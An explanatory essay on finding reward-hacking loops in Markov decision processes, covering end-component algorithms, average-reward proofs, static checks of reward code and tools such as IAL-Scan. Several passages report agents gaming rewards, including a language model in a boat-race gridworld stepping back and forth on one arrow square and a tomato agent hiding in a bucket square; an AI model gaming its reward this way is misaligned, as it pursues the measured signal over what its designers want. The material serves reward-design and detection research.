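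A model can have exponentially many end components, since they may overlap and contain one another. A checker therefore searches only for the maximal ones, those not contained in any larger end component. Each state belongs to at most one maximal end component.

The basic algorithm follows the definition:

1. Split the graph into strongly connected parts.
2. In each part, delete every action that might lead outside it, and drop any state that has no actions left.
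3. If a part lost nothing, it is a maximal end component. Otherwise, return to step 1 with what remains of it.

In the original three rooms, A, B and C form one part, and only the move from C to G leads out. After the algorithm deletes that move, the other three moves still connect the rooms, so the second pass deletes nothing and the lap is a maximal end component. If the model represents the finished episode as a state that leads only to itself, G is another maximal end component, with a reward of 0 per step.

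*Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a method for finding end components whose expected running time is nearly proportional to the number of arrows. For models too large to list state by state, Bansal and Singh work with compressed descriptions of sets of states. They save time by deleting some actions early. Once their program has found every state reachable from some starting point, it can delete any action that may lead into that set from outside, because there is no way back and the action therefore can't belong to an end component. On 368 benchmark models, their program solved 19 more than its closest competitor within the time limit, and it was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved.

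### The best average reward inside a component

The next step is to find the highest long-run average reward per step in each maximal end component, which replaces the largest cycle mean. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2017) notes that this maximum is the same for every state in the component, since the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1.

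One way to compute it is linear programming, which maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), the share of all steps on which the agent takes action a in state s. In the form given in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program maximises

Σ r(s, a) x(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for the action. The shares can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there.

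Suppose the door from C to A sticks half the time, leaving the robot in C, and the robot loses the usual 0.1 on each try. It needs two tries on average to get through, so it spends a quarter of its steps in A, a quarter in B and half in C. Its average reward is therefore 0.225 − 0.025 − 0.05 = 0.15. When a state has several actions, the solution also shows which to take, so the designer can see the loop as well as its value. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the policy gives each action a probability equal to its share divided by the total share of its state.

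Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, and here the dual provides a proof that a designer can check by hand. It looks for a number ρ, and a number h(s) for each state, such that every action satisfies

ρ + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. If these inequalities hold, no policy in the component can average more than ρ. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) traces this observation, stated there for costs, to Manne in 1960. With the sticking door, ρ = 0.15 works if h is 0 in A, −0.75 in B and −0.5 in C. If a designer can find values of h that work with ρ = 0, the component contains no loop that pays on average. The final costs from Bellman-Ford give the same kind of proof in a model without chance.

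Policy iteration is the other standard method. It starts with any policy and computes the gain and bias of each state. The gain is the long-run average reward starting from that state, and the bias is how much extra the agent collects before its rewards settle to that average. The method then switches to actions that lead to states with a higher gain. If there are none, it looks for actions that improve the reward plus the expected bias of the next state. When neither step changes the policy, the policy is optimal. Křetínský and Meggendorfer warn that the second step must consider only actions that already maximise the gain. A standard textbook prints a version that considers all actions, which they call erroneous, although the textbook's proofs use the correct rule.

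Linear programming takes polynomial time but is slow in practice. Policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds, though it rarely does. It is much faster when the model is first split into maximal end components and each is solved separately. On a 960-state model of a client-server system, this cut the processor time of Křetínský and Meggendorfer's policy iteration from 1,129 seconds to 6.

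A simpler method, value iteration, computes the best total for one step, then two steps, and so on, and measures how fast the total grows. In the original lap, the total from A grows by 0.9, then −0.1, then −0.1, and the pattern repeats. A checker that stopped at the wrong moment could report a negative average for a lap whose average is positive. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a safe procedure for a single component. It adds a chance of staying put to every state, which breaks the repeating pattern, and stops only when the latest increases are nearly equal across all states. The paper also shows that a stopping rule conjectured for models with several components doesn't work.

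### Pumping, gambling and zero components

The average reward doesn't fully determine what happens to the total reward. Baier and colleagues classify end components by how the total can behave. They assume whole-number rewards, and the rewards in the three rooms meet this assumption once they are all multiplied by ten.

The counterpart of a rewarding cycle is a pumping end component, one in which some policy makes the total reward climb to infinity with probability 1. The original lap is an example, as it adds 0.7 each time. Baier and colleagues prove that an end component is pumping exactly when its best average reward is above zero, so a checker can test for pumping in polynomial time.

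A component is weight-divergent if some policy makes the total reward exceed every threshold at some point, even if it falls back afterwards. Every pumping component is weight-divergent. So is a lobby where the robot can either wait, which earns 0, or toss a fair coin, which earns 1 or −1. The robot's best average reward is zero, but if it keeps tossing, its total will at some point pass 1,000.

A component is gambling if its best average is zero and some policy with that average makes the total swing without limit in both directions. The coin without the option to wait is the simplest example. When the best average is zero, a component is weight-divergent if and only if it is gambling.

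In a zero end component, every cycle sums to zero. Suppose the only rewards in the three rooms are 1 for entering B and −1 for going from C to A. The total is then always 0 or 1, however many laps the robot makes, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages another lap.

A component can also fit none of the four kinds. For example, if the reward at B is only 0.2, the total reward of a robot that keeps doing laps falls without limit.

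Baier and colleagues' main algorithm decides weight-divergence in polynomial time. It first computes the highest average reward any policy can achieve. If this is positive, the answer is yes, and if it is negative, the answer is no. If it is zero, the algorithm examines the set of states that an optimal policy settles into. If any cycle the policy can follow there has rewards that don't sum to zero, the answer is yes. Otherwise, the algorithm flattens the set. It picks one state as a hub, gives every other state in the set a single move to the hub with the same total reward as the old route, and moves all the ways out to the hub. It then repeats the test. Each flattening removes one action, so the process must end.

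When the best average is zero, an algorithm can also find, in polynomial time, a gambling policy that always takes the same action in the same state, or a zero component inside a larger one. In general, both problems are NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known for them. The hard cases matter little for checking rewards, because their best average is positive or negative. A positive average is already a warning sign, and a negative one rules out unlimited reward.

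Whether a gambling component is a real exploit depends on which policies are allowed. Baier and colleagues prove that, if every state is reachable and can reach the goal, the best expected total before reaching the goal is finite exactly when the model has no weight-divergent component. The coin fails this test because the robot can toss until it is 1,000 ahead and then leave, and it will succeed with probability 1. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, generalise the negative cycle to a "transition cycle", a set of action frequencies in which arrivals and departures balance in every state, and use linear programming to check whether any has a negative cost. The coin has no negative-cost transition cycle, so by their test the best total is finite. The two results are compatible because Guillot and Stauffer allow only policies that finish in a finite expected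 number of steps, and waiting to be ahead on a fair coin takes infinitely long on average.

For an agent in training, the second definition is usually more accurate. With any fixed step limit, the expected profit from a fair coin is zero, whatever stopping rule the agent uses. A designer can therefore treat pumping components as the main warning sign.

### A lap with a ten per cent chance of ending

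Now suppose that in the three rooms, with their original rewards and no sticking door, each attempt to return from C to A ends the episode with probability 0.1. When this happens, the robot still loses 0.1 for the move but doesn't get the 5 for reaching G.

The search for end components deletes both actions in C because each can lead out of the rooms. This leaves C with no actions, which rules out B and then A. No end component therefore contains the lap. The only one left is the finished episode, which has an average reward of 0, so the check passes.

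But the robot still does best by always looping and never using the exit. If V is the expected total from A when it always loops, then V = 0.7 + 0.9V, so V = 7.0, while leaving at once earns 5.7. In C, looping again is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 6.2, and exiting is worth 4.9.

The certificate is true, but as in a model without chance, a limit on reward doesn't guarantee that the robot leaves. With a stopping probability of 1 per cent, looping would earn 70 and the check would still pass. Looping earns more than leaving whenever the stopping probability is below about 12 per cent. Many environments can end by chance like this, for example when a walking robot falls or a game character dies.

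The cruder search does better here. The graph still has arrows from A to B to C and back to A, so Bellman-Ford reports the lap. If it finds a cycle that lies in no end component, the designer knows that the reward is limited but that repeating the cycle may still be worthwhile. They can check by computing the policy with the highest expected total reward. Guillot and Stauffer's linear program does this by finding the expected number of times the agent takes each action. Here it gives an expected ten entries into B and no exits through G. The designer can also remove the accidental ending from the model and send the robot to A every time, which makes the lap a pumping component again.

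Discounting can cause the same failure, because a discount factor γ has the same effect on expected reward as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. If a designer writes the discount into the transition probabilities, the only end component left is the terminal state, and the check passes every reward function.

### Estimated probabilities

Designers often estimate transition probabilities from recorded runs. Errors in these estimates don't affect the end components as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions, because end components depend only on which probabilities are above zero. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this fact to show that the average reward changes continuously with the probabilities. For example, if the door to A sticks 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the average falls from 0.15 to about 0.12. The verdict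 changes only if the door sticks at least seven times in eight.

A probability wrongly set to zero is a more serious error. In the ten per cent example, a designer who records 20 attempts to return to A has a 12 per cent chance of seeing no endings. The estimated model then contains a pumping component that doesn't exist, so the check wrongly reports unlimited reward.

The same error can hide a component. Suppose the robot can wait in C without penalty, and the door to A has a 1 per cent chance of opening at each step. The lap now earns 0.8 over about 102 steps, so it is still pumping. But there is a 37 per cent chance that the door never opens in 100 recorded steps of waiting. If it doesn't, the estimated model has no way back from C, and the check misses the exploit.

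Some designers add a small probability to every transition to avoid zeros. If this gives every action a chance of ending the episode, the only end component left is the finished episode, and the check passes whatever the reward function is.

A finite number of runs can't rule out a transition that hasn't been observed. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that one missed transition, however unlikely, can change the probability of eventually reaching a goal from 0 to 1. The designer must therefore know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the probability of any that are. If the lower bound is 0.1, trying an action 44 times reduces the chance of missing a given outcome to below 1 per cent, but if it is 0.01, this takes 459 tries.

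Kueffner and colleagues also found a mistake in many published methods, which collect data, compute a confidence interval, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough. An interval that is right 95 per cent of the time at a fixed sample size can be wrong more often if the decision to stop sampling depends on the data. A designer who keeps sampling until a loop's estimated average is safely below zero would make the same mistake. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. On average, their implementation needed a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

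## Why the checks flag intended patrols

Searches for cycles and end components flag the lap the patrol's designer intended, even when the rewards and probabilities are exact. A short argument shows that no better algorithm could avoid this.

### Same inputs, same verdict

1. A check is a program, so its verdict depends only on its inputs.
2. The exit designer and the patrol designer supply the same inputs: the same four doors, the same four rewards and, if the check uses them, the same discount factor and step limit.
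3. The check therefore gives both designers the same verdict on the lap.
4. The lap is a fault for the exit designer and the task itself for the patrol designer. A verdict of "fault" is wrong for one of them, and so is a verdict of "no fault".

Recordings of the agent don't help, because both designers would train on the same reward in the same rooms, so the same training program would produce the same range of agents and runs.

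The argument doesn't depend on the three rooms either. For any rewarding cycle a check finds, there could be a designer who wants exactly what the reward function measures, and who would therefore want the agent to follow that cycle.

The argument shows only that no check can correctly decide for every designer whether a cycle is a fault using just the model and the reward. A check can still establish that a rewarding cycle exists. From that finding, a designer who wants the agent to exit learns that the reward needs repair, and one who wants it to patrol learns that patrolling is rewarded.

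According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), people usually find such loopholes by observing undesirable behaviour and then realising that the reward function encourages it. A cycle search can automate the second step, but someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is undesirable.

### A race with two rewarding cycles

The same model can also contain both a wanted loop and an unwanted one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments, includes a boat race on a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The boat loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. The designers want the boat to go round the track, but it can also step back and forth, onto and off one arrow square.

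Arrow squares and plain squares alternate around the ring, so a boat that starts on a plain square and does laps earns 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, for a total of 4 per lap of eight moves. A boat that steps on and off the first arrow square earns the same sequence of rewards, for a total of 1 every two moves, so both cycles average 0.5 per move. Because the sequences are identical, no discount factor or step limit can make one loop worth more than the other.

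Leike and colleagues distinguish the loops with a performance function hidden from the agent. It measures clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, so stepping back and forth scores zero. They ask how an agent that cannot see this function could know that one way of earning the reward is less valid than the other.

In the same model, a careless designer who knows that laps are the task may dismiss every loop warning as a false positive, including the warning about the two-move loop, which is a real exploit.

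Their tomato-watering environment has a similar pair of loops. Each tomato plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step, so the agent has to keep going round to water them. Its reward is the number of plants that look watered. If it steps into a square with a bucket, all the plants look watered, and it can collect the maximum reward by staying there. Leike and colleagues point out that, for all the agent can tell, stepping into the square might have turned on a sprinkler, which would make staying there an excellent solution.

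### Hackability compares two reward functions

The formal definition of reward hacking also requires more than one reward function. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, for the same environment. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

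J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

For the exit designer, R₁ is the task reward without the payment at B, and R₂ is the reward in the file. At γ = 0.99 the returns from A are:

| Policy | Task reward alone | Reward in the file |
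|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 4.60 | 5.60 |
| Lap forever | −10.00 | 23.67 |

The two functions rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. For the patrol designer, the task reward and the reward in the file are the same function, so they rank the policies identically and the pair is unhackable. Applying the definition requires both functions, and a check run on the file alone has only one.

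It is almost impossible to write a reward that is unhackable whatever the true reward turns out to be when the set of policies contains all stochastic policies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

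The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. Stochastic policies can vary these weights slightly in every direction the environment allows. If the two reward functions don't rank the policies identically, some small change will raise one return and lower the other. This is still true when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. The result does not extend to finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for finite sets, unhackable pairs of reward functions with different rankings always exist.

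The three-room example shows how strict the definition is. At γ = 0.9, both of the exit designer's reward functions favour leaving, and the robot's only choice is how often to leave when it is in C. The two functions therefore rank all stochastic policies identically, so the pair is unhackable.

Now suppose the robot can also wait in any room for the usual cost of 0.1. One policy goes to B and waits there forever, which is worth 0 under the reward in the file and −1 under the task reward. Another waits in A, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of setting off for the exit, which is worth −0.47 under the reward in the file and −0.56 under the task reward. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of functions is now hackable. The best policy under both functions is still to leave at once.

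Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A tool that labelled every reward function hackable would usually be right but wouldn't help anyone decide what to repair.

### Clues in the structure

The same-inputs argument assumes the two designers submit identical files. In practice their files would probably differ, and some differences might hint at what each designer wants.

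A terminal state may be a goal, but episodes can also end in failure. In the island environment of Leike and colleagues, the episode ends when the robot enters the water, which breaks it, and in cart-pole it ends when the pole falls. The reward for entering a terminal state is a better clue than the state's existence, since a large positive reward suggests a goal. However, the patrol designer also gives a reward of 5 at G.

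A loop can still be an exploit when the task has no terminal state, as in the boat race. Without an exit, the sign of a cycle's total reward is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the designer removes the exit from the three rooms and subtracts 0.3 from every reward. A lap now sums to −0.2 instead of 0.7, so the search stops reporting it. But every policy loses the same 0.3 per step, so their ranking stays the same. In a model with no exits, finding the loop with the highest reward per step is therefore more useful than checking whether any loop has a positive total.

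The largest reward doesn't reliably identify the task either. Reaching G gives 5 and entering B gives 1, but the patrol designer may have set the reward at G high so that the robot returns to its charger at the end of the shift. In a 30-step shift, the robot can enter B ten times and collect 10 there, twice the reward at G. In the boat race, every arrow gives the same reward, so the largest reward doesn't favour either loop. Comparing a loop's total reward with the largest single reward can still help a designer decide which warnings to read first, because a loop that can yield more deserves attention whether or not it is the task.

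A time limit doesn't necessarily mean that the task should end. Leike and colleagues limit all their environments to 100 steps, which allows twelve full laps in the boat race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the same environments for language models and cuts the limit to 50 steps because of computing costs, without changing the task. A limit is informative when it is too short for even one lap, since the designer can't have expected the agent to complete one.

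The length of a loop doesn't reliably distinguish exploits from intended behaviour either. In the boat race, the exploit is the shorter loop, taking two moves while the lap takes eight. But the bicycle's unwanted circles were up to 50 metres in radius, and one stride of a walking robot is a short loop that the designer wants.

The environment's appearance can be a stronger clue. A person who sees a ring of arrows will probably guess that the boat should follow them. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether language models would do the same by giving each model a text map and a list of actions, but no goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an average of 24.07 in visible reward and 48.42 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 and 12.66, and in one episode it settled into stepping back and forth between two squares.

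When Çağatan and Zhao also told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, because the Thinking model did better without being told the goal. Still, the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

The arrows on the map are extra information about what the designer wants. A graph with numbered nodes and the same rewards wouldn't contain it.

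### From a verdict to a probability

A check could also estimate how likely a cycle is to be a fault. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the training environment it was written for. They infer the true objective from this evidence and use the result to plan cautiously in new environments.

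This approach would also give the exit designer and the patrol designer the same answer, because its inputs are the same for both. But that answer could be a probability for each reading, and these probabilities could be accurate across many designers. Their accuracy would depend on how common patrols are.

Tasks like patrols are common in robotics. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that repeatedly sweeps an area and earns reward when it finds rubbish, which can appear anywhere. The robot is judged by its average reward per step because the job never ends. Inspection rounds are also ongoing jobs. In a finite, deterministic model with no terminal states, doing such a job well means repeating a cycle.

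Walking can also be a rewarding cycle. If the state describes the robot's joints but not how far it has travelled, each stride returns the robot to the same state while earning a reward for speed. *goodhart*, audieleon's program for checking reward configurations, lets the designer mark a reward as intentional. One of its examples does this for a reward for staying alive and another for velocity.

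The share of patrols among the reward functions being checked affects a cycle search's precision, which is the percentage of its warnings that are about faults. Suppose a laboratory has 130 reward functions. One hundred are for tasks that should end, and ten of these contain an exploitable loop. The other 30 are for patrols, each with a rewarding cycle that the designer wants and no other rewarding cycles. A perfect cycle search flags 40 functions, all ten with exploits and the 30 patrols, so its precision is only 25 per cent.

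If the laboratory had five patrols instead of 30, the search would flag 15 functions with a precision of 67 per cent. With 90 patrols, precision would be 10 per cent. The search works equally well in all three cases, and only the mix of tasks differs.

A precision measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on another. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that a set of detectors achieved 78.4 per cent precision on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. They list repetitive behaviour as one sign of an agent gaming its reward. Yet their test environments include four simulated bodies that learn to move, such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and a good gait is repetitive.

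Some of their detectors compare the reward with a true objective for each environment, so detection doesn't have to rely on repetition. Three researchers and two industry practitioners proposed these objectives in interviews, and the team then held three rounds of rating to reach agreement. A cycle search has no true objective to compare against, so the 78.4 per cent is not an estimate of how well it would do.

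### What anti-loop repairs do to a patrol

False positives waste time, and acting on one can remove the behavior the designer wanted. Suppose the patrol designer responds to the warning with the repair that worked for the exit designer, replacing the reward at B with potentials of 1 in B and C and 0 in A and G. Each lap now loses 0.3. With a 30-step limit, the repair changes the best plan from one that includes nine laps to one that leaves after three steps, having entered B once.

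*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that potential-based shaping leaves the expected total reward along a loop unchanged, so no other choice of potentials would restore the patrol. This property suits the designer who wants the agent to exit. But for the designer who wants it to patrol, the reward at B was the task reward, and potentials can't replace it.

The boat race has the same problem. Leike and colleagues observe that its reward is not potential-based, which helps explain the two-move exploit. But if a designer replaced the arrow rewards with potentials on the eight squares, the potentials would cancel over a lap, leaving only the −1 for each of its eight moves, a total of −8.

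Potentials do no such damage when a designer adds them to the task reward and leaves that reward in place. Jiang and colleagues did this with their sweeping robot, and proved that the best policy for the original reward is still recoverable. They also tested a stricter method called shielding, which blocks any action that breaks a given rule. In some experiments they chose rules that the best policy had to break, and the agents with shaping still learned that policy while the shielded agents could not. A shield that blocked repeated laps would likewise prevent an agent from learning to patrol.

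Another common repair is to limit how often an agent receives a bonus. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) train agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". They give the agent a small bonus for completing a relevant simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", but at most once per episode for each simpler instruction, "to prevent cycles".

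If the agent completes the main task, they also subtract the bonuses from its final reward, adjusted for discounting, so a successful run earns the same as it would have without bonuses. And they keep each bonus small enough that a failed run can't earn more than an optimal one. Both safeguards assume the episode has a fixed maximum length and that the task reward comes only when the agent reaches a goal.

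These assumptions suit the exit designer, whose robot leaves immediately if B gives a reward only once. The patrol designer's robot would also leave immediately, ending the patrol. Raising the limit to three rewards would let it complete two laps before leaving.

Subtracting the bonuses at G would make the patrol even less attractive, because every lap, including the first, would then lower the robot's total. A robot that made nine laps and then left would finish with 2.0, the reward at G minus 30 step penalties, while one that left at once would finish with 4.7.

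A designer who knows which loop is the task can make a more precise repair. In the boat race, after the first reward, an arrow could give a reward only if the arrow just before it on the track gave the previous one. The state would have to record which arrow gave the last reward. A full lap would still earn 4, while stepping back and forth on the same arrow would lose 2 every two moves after the first reward.

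## Checking reward code without running it

A designer often has the reward code long before anyone has listed the environment's states and moves. A static check examines the code, or a description of it, without running the code. It takes seconds and needs no trained agent, so the designer can repeat it after every edit. The three main kinds of static check differ in what they examine.

| Practice | What it reads | What a pass amounts to |
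|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | The text of the reward function, and sometimes of the environment | A proof about the code, if the analysis covers all of it |
| Analysis of declared terms | A list of rewards that the designer writes, with the size and type of each | A proof or an estimate about the list |
| Review by a language model | The code, its names and comments, and usually a description of the task | An opinion |

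### A payment that the code can make only once

In the three-room example, the reward function might look like this in Python:

```python
def reward(room, next_room):
    r = -0.1
    if room == "A" and next_room == "B":
        r += 1
    if next_room == "G":
        r += 5
    return r
```

The function doesn't limit how often it gives a reward of 1 for entering B. The exit designer can add a limit with flags, which are true-or-false values that the program keeps between steps. Below, `paid` holds one flag for each of the two rewards, and both flags start each episode as false.

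```python
def reward(room, next_room, paid):
    r = -0.1
    if room == "A" and next_room == "B" and not paid["B"]:
        paid["B"] = True
        r += 1
    if next_room == "G" and not paid["G"]:
        paid["G"] = True
        r += 5
    return r
```

The second version allows a proof. Suppose a reward function can add a positive amount in k places, and the amounts are constants p₁ to p_k. Suppose also that

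1. the code makes payment i only when flag i is false,
2. the code sets flag i to true whenever it makes payment i, and
3. nothing sets a flag back to false before the episode ends.

Then the total positive reward in an episode is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k. The first time the code gives reward pᵢ, flag i becomes true and stays true, so the code can't give that reward again. Every other reward is zero or negative, so the return is also at most this sum. Discounting can't increase the positive rewards, so the bound holds for every discount factor.

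In the example the limit is 1 + 5 = 6, slightly more than the 5.7 that the robot can actually earn.

The same conditions rule out cycles with a positive total reward. If the state includes the flags, a path that returns to its starting state must end with the flags it began with. Each positive reward comes with a permanent change to a flag, so the path can't include any positive rewards, and its total reward can't exceed zero.

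This certificate holds for any arrangement of rooms and doors and any transition probabilities. The patrol designer can also use it as a warning, because code that can never give a total reward above 6 in an episode can't keep rewarding patrols all night.

The episode ends at G, but that rule is part of the environment and doesn't appear in the reward function. Without the flag at G, a checker that reads only this function has to allow for the possibility that the robot enters G repeatedly.

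The third condition is usually the hardest to check. The function receives `paid` from outside, so the checker has to search the rest of the program for anything that changes it. In Python, another part of the program may refer to the same dictionary by a different name. Some games also reset themselves in the middle of a run. audieleon gives the example of Road Runner, where dying can act as a reset that lets the agent replay a level. If the reset also clears the flags, the agent can collect the same rewards again.

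The agent must also be able to observe the flags. Otherwise the same move from A to B earns 1 on one occasion and nothing on the next, for no reason the agent can detect.

### Payments whose size varies

Many rewards vary from step to step. A walking robot, for example, may earn 0.5 times its speed on every step. Interval analysis bounds such rewards by computing the range of each expression from the ranges of its inputs. If the speed is always between 0 and 4, the reward per step is between 0 and 2, and the total over an episode of 1,000 steps is at most 2,000. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check that the outputs of control programs stay within their permitted ranges.

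A limit of 2,000 is correct but may not help much, and for some rewards interval analysis gives a limit that is far too high. Suppose a robot's reward at each step is its previous distance to a fixed target minus its current distance, and it can move at most 0.1 metres per step. Each step then earns between −0.1 and 0.1, so the analysis gives a limit of 100 for 1,000 steps. If the robot starts three metres from the target, the true limit is 3, because the reward it loses by moving away cancels what it gains by coming back.

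To prove the tighter limit, a checker must detect that the code computes the same expression for the old state and the new state and subtracts one result from the other. This is the undiscounted potential-based form again, and here the checker can establish it from the code alone. The proof fails if the two expressions differ at all, for example because the code measures one distance before the target moves and the other after.

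### The same code in two buildings

The first version of the reward function, without flags, is faulty only in some buildings. In the original building, the robot can collect the reward for entering B from A on every lap. If a second building had the same rooms but no door from C back to A, the robot could collect that reward only once. A checker that reads only the reward code can't tell the two buildings apart.

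For most rewards for events, the code sets how much the event is worth, but the environment determines how often it can happen. A reward for picking up a key is safe if the agent can't put the key down, and a reward for hitting a green block is safe if the block doesn't come back.

A proof about one program can easily miss a loop that depends on another, as a case from industry shows. Siboni and colleagues had a language model write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a slab thinner over several passes. They then used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to prove three safety properties for all 174 controllers they checked: a controller never rolls the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the limit on a single reduction, and never requests a negative reduction.

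The controller with the highest reward still got stuck on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range used to develop it. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm and got to 5.400015 mm. That left 3.400015 mm to remove, and the largest reduction allowed at that point was 3.4 mm. The controller would have finished the job if the remainder had been within the limit, but because it was 0.000015 mm over, the controller requested a cautious reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any request below 1 mm as no reduction, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended.

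All three proofs were correct, but none concerned progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more requirement would have exposed the fault: the controller must request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill can remove it. But to write that requirement, someone has to know the simulator's rule about small reductions, which isn't in the controller's code.

### Why every tool must approximate

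If the environment is also a program, a checker can read its code too and may find the door from C to A there. But no checker can determine for every program whether a given event can recur.

We can show why by building any computer program P into a version of the three rooms where the door from C to A starts locked. On every step, the building's controller runs one more instruction of P, and unlocks the door permanently if P finishes. The robot can wait in C indefinitely, so it can collect the payment at B a second time if and only if P eventually finishes. A checker that always gave the right answer about this second payment could be used to find out whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

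A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle list all the computer's states and search them for cycles. This is impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

A practical tool therefore has to accept false alarms, missed loops or undecided cases. Many tools accept false alarms and over-approximate, meaning they consider every behaviour the program might have and perhaps some that it can't. For example, the flag check assumes that the agent can trigger every reward on every step unless a flag prevents it. Passing such a check proves that there are no exploitable loops, but failing it shows only that the code by itself doesn't prevent repetition, so somebody still has to check whether the doors allow it.

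Other tools report only loops they can confirm, for example by finding a sequence of actions that collects the same reward twice. Their warnings are reliable, but a pass is only weak evidence that the code has no such loops.

### Measured errors of a loop detector

The best figures on how often static loop detection goes wrong on real code come from a related problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a tool for checking programs that repeatedly call a language model, run the software tools the model selects, and feed the results back to it. Such a program may never stop, and each round costs money. IAL-Scan looks for these loops rather than faults in reward functions, but it similarly has to determine whether a path can repeat and whether anything limits the repetition.

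IAL-Scan first translates the Python code into a graph of loops, model calls, tool calls and changes to stored data. It then finds the graph's strongly connected components, as a search for end components does, and keeps those that the program can reach and that consume resources or add to stored data on each round. Next it checks whether an effective limit covers the whole loop. Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and discards those it classifies as harmless.

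The tool doesn't count every exit as a limit. In one project, a loop continues as long as the language model keeps calling web search, and each round makes the stored conversation longer. The program leaves the loop if the model stops calling search, but nothing forces it to stop. The door from C to G similarly lets the robot leave without limiting the number of laps.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects with 33 million lines of code. It raised 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed each alert by hand and confirmed 68 as real failures, a precision of 91.9 per cent.

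In the other six cases the loop was real but limited, and IAL-Scan had missed the limit. Two programs kept a counter outside the body of the loop. One relied on a framework's default limit of three rounds, which did not appear in its own code. Another capped its tool calls at two, one combined a retry budget with timeouts, and the last was a two-turn exchange. A reward checker would have the same trouble with a one-time flag that is stored in a different file or set by a library's defaults.

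The high precision depends heavily on the final review. The static analysis alone produced 340 candidates, of which 272 were false alarms, a precision of 20 per cent. It took 3.8 seconds per project on average and gave the same candidates on each of three runs.

Missed loops are harder to count. Hou and colleagues also searched for such loops with two other systems, both based on GPT-5.5, and reviewed 239 places that these systems flagged but IAL-Scan did not. Seven were real failures. The 68 real failures that IAL-Scan found are therefore at most 91 per cent of the total (68 out of 75). The comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan's static analysis had found at least one candidate, so nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed loops.

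These error rates don't apply directly to reward functions. An agent program that can call a paid service without limit is faulty whatever its purpose, but a loop in a reward function may be an intended patrol, so a reward checker's precision also depends on how many of the loops it finds are intended.

### Checking a declared list of rewards

A designer can avoid many of the difficulties of reading code by describing the rewards separately. The open-source tool *goodhart* takes such descriptions as input. The designer lists each reward's name, size and type, such as "terminal" for a reward at the end of an episode or "per step" for one given on every step. The list can also include facts about the environment. In one of the tool's sample files, for a navigation task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.001, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of discovering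 the goal.

The project's page cites Sheridan (2026), *Catching Goodhart's Law Before Training*, but the paper is hard to find, and no one seems to have tested the tool independently. The claims that follow are the author's own.

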